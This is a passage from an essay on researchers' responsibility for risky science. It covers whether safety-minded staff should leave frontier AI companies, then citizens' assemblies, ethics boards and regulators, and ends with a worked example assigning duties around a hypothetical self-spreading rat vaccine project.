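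Five days later Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He argued that safety work there was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. In September he told the UN Security Council that the companies admit to catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

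There is a good case for staying, and Bengio concedes part of it. Employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but kept his job, as did his colleague Samuel Marks. If the most worried people leave, the remaining staff, who will be less worried on average, will make the next decision. The July statement on pacing AI was also influential largely because the industry's own employees signed it.

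The Manhattan Project does not settle who is responsible. Joseph Rotblat left, but the work continued. Some scientists who stayed tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists led by James Franck advised against a surprise attack on Japan, and 70 scientists signed a petition by Leo Szilard in July. The government still dropped the bomb in August.

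Resigning in public, which Rotblat could not do, does at least get attention. Coxon's post had over 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). There is much less evidence that it changed what the companies did. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared what the pressure to race would lead to. His warning was therefore mostly a judgement about the future, which his colleagues could share without agreeing that they should leave.

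Everyone involved had interests at stake. Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his shares would have vested, but he still owned part of OpenAI. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit building what he hopes will be safer AI, and his letter invites people who leave to join work like his. The people who stayed had salaries, and many had shares in companies preparing to go public. On balance, they had a stronger financial reason to conclude that staying was right than Coxon had to conclude that it was wrong.

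People who leave an AI company can still work on AI risk from outside. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, explains that he was moving to METR, which reviews the companies' claims about risk. Outside evaluators have less access than employees, but a company manager can't reassign them when a launch is close.

Staying at a company is easier to defend for someone who can stop a launch, change a design or publish a bad result than for someone whose work mainly reassures customers. People are poor judges of which description fits them. Bengio admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. Anyone who stays should therefore decide early what would make them leave and tell somebody outside the company, without revealing its legitimate secrets. Even Rotblat, who had such a condition, found reasons to delay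 leaving.

### Giving the public a say

Jacob Bronowski, a mathematician and writer, complained in *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist* that the public blames scientists to avoid responsibility for its own decisions. His complaint is fair only when the public has had a chance to decide. Voters rarely choose a government for its policy on viruses or AI, so some countries have tried more direct methods.

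In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people hear from experts, discuss a question for several days or weekends, and make recommendations. Denmark held an early version on gene technology in 1987, and parliament afterwards excluded the genetic engineering of animals from its first national biotechnology research programme. This is one of the clearer cases of a lay panel influencing which research received funding.

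The effect of assemblies on other subjects has depended on how governments handled their recommendations. In Ireland in 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion. The government held a referendum on the constitutional change the next year, and about two-thirds of voters approved it. In France, 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate policy. President Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered, but the government weakened or dropped many of them, and in 2021 the members gave its response an average rating of 3.3 out of 10.

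An independent board can apply a rule to each research project, which a legislature cannot easily do. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists should not grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament made this law in 1990 and created a regulator to license embryo research. Most of the regulator's members must be neither doctors nor embryo researchers. The limit lasted for decades, probably because it was precise and legally binding, and because the regulator could refuse a licence.

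A board that a company appoints can only advise it, but the company sometimes takes the advice, and members can put pressure on it by resigning publicly. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018. The next year it accepted the board's advice not to put face recognition on its body cameras. In 2022 it announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools, although most of the board had opposed even a limited trial of such drones with the police. Nine members publicly resigned, and the company paused the project.

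Assemblies seem best suited to deciding which risks people will accept for which benefits, and boards to checking whether a project stays within those limits. Neither achieves much unless someone with power has to act on its findings or explain in public why not. Both are slow compared with an AI company that can train a new model in a few months, so they have to settle general rules before an urgent case arrives.

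### One project, worked through

Suppose a start-up pays a university laboratory to develop a vaccine that spreads by itself among wild rats. The rats carry a fever that kills 5,000 people a year in a poor region on the border between two countries. The scientists plan to add a gene from the fever virus to a harmless rat virus, infect a few hundred rats and release them. The vaccine could save thousands of lives. But nobody could recall it, it would cross the border, and it might change as it spread. Other people would also learn from the research how to make engineered viruses spread.

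A start-up should not decide alone how much to spend on safety. Suppose it has $30 million, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape that would do $2 billion of damage. The expected cost to the public is $2 million a year. But the start-up can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $30,000 a year. Even honest directors would probably spend too little on containment unless the government made them insure against the damage the company couldn't pay for.

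| Who | Before the work starts | If something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lead scientist | Asks outside virologists and ecologists what could happen, and writes down which results would stop the work | Stops the work and reports the same day |
| Other staff | Learn the stopping conditions, and may refuse tasks without losing their jobs | Report to the regulator if the lead scientist doesn't |
| Company | Pays for containment and insurance, and gives up any right to suppress safety results | Pays for the delay and any damage |
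| Government | Has a regulator, separate from any agency funding the work, license each stage, and consults the neighbouring country | Enforces the halt and warns the neighbour |
| Citizens' assembly from both sides of the border | Recommends whether a release is worth the risk, and both governments have to reply in public | Meets again before any release if the risk has changed |

In the second year, a technician finds the vaccine virus in mice in another room. The virus was supposed to infect only rats, so finding it in mice is one of the agreed conditions for stopping the research. The lead scientist suspects a contaminated sample and wants to repeat the test before telling anyone, because the company's investors are meeting the following week. Repeating the test is sensible, but the research has to stop first, because an early halt matters a great deal if the mice are infected and loses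 only a few days if they aren't.

If the scientist keeps the experiment running and an infected mouse escapes, the scientist has been reckless. The company shares the blame if it made the next payment depend on meeting a deadline, and so does the regulator if it ignored the technician's call. Their shares do not have to add up to 100 percent, because each could have prevented the escape. The technician who noticed and reported the problem is not to blame, even though they helped make the virus.

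Suppose instead that the halt stays in place and new tests confirm that the virus can infect mice. The scientists can say how easily it spreads among mice, and the company can say whether it will pay for a safer version. The regulator then decides whether laboratory work may resume. Before any release, the assembly would have to consider the vaccine's effect on a second species, and both governments would then have to consent.
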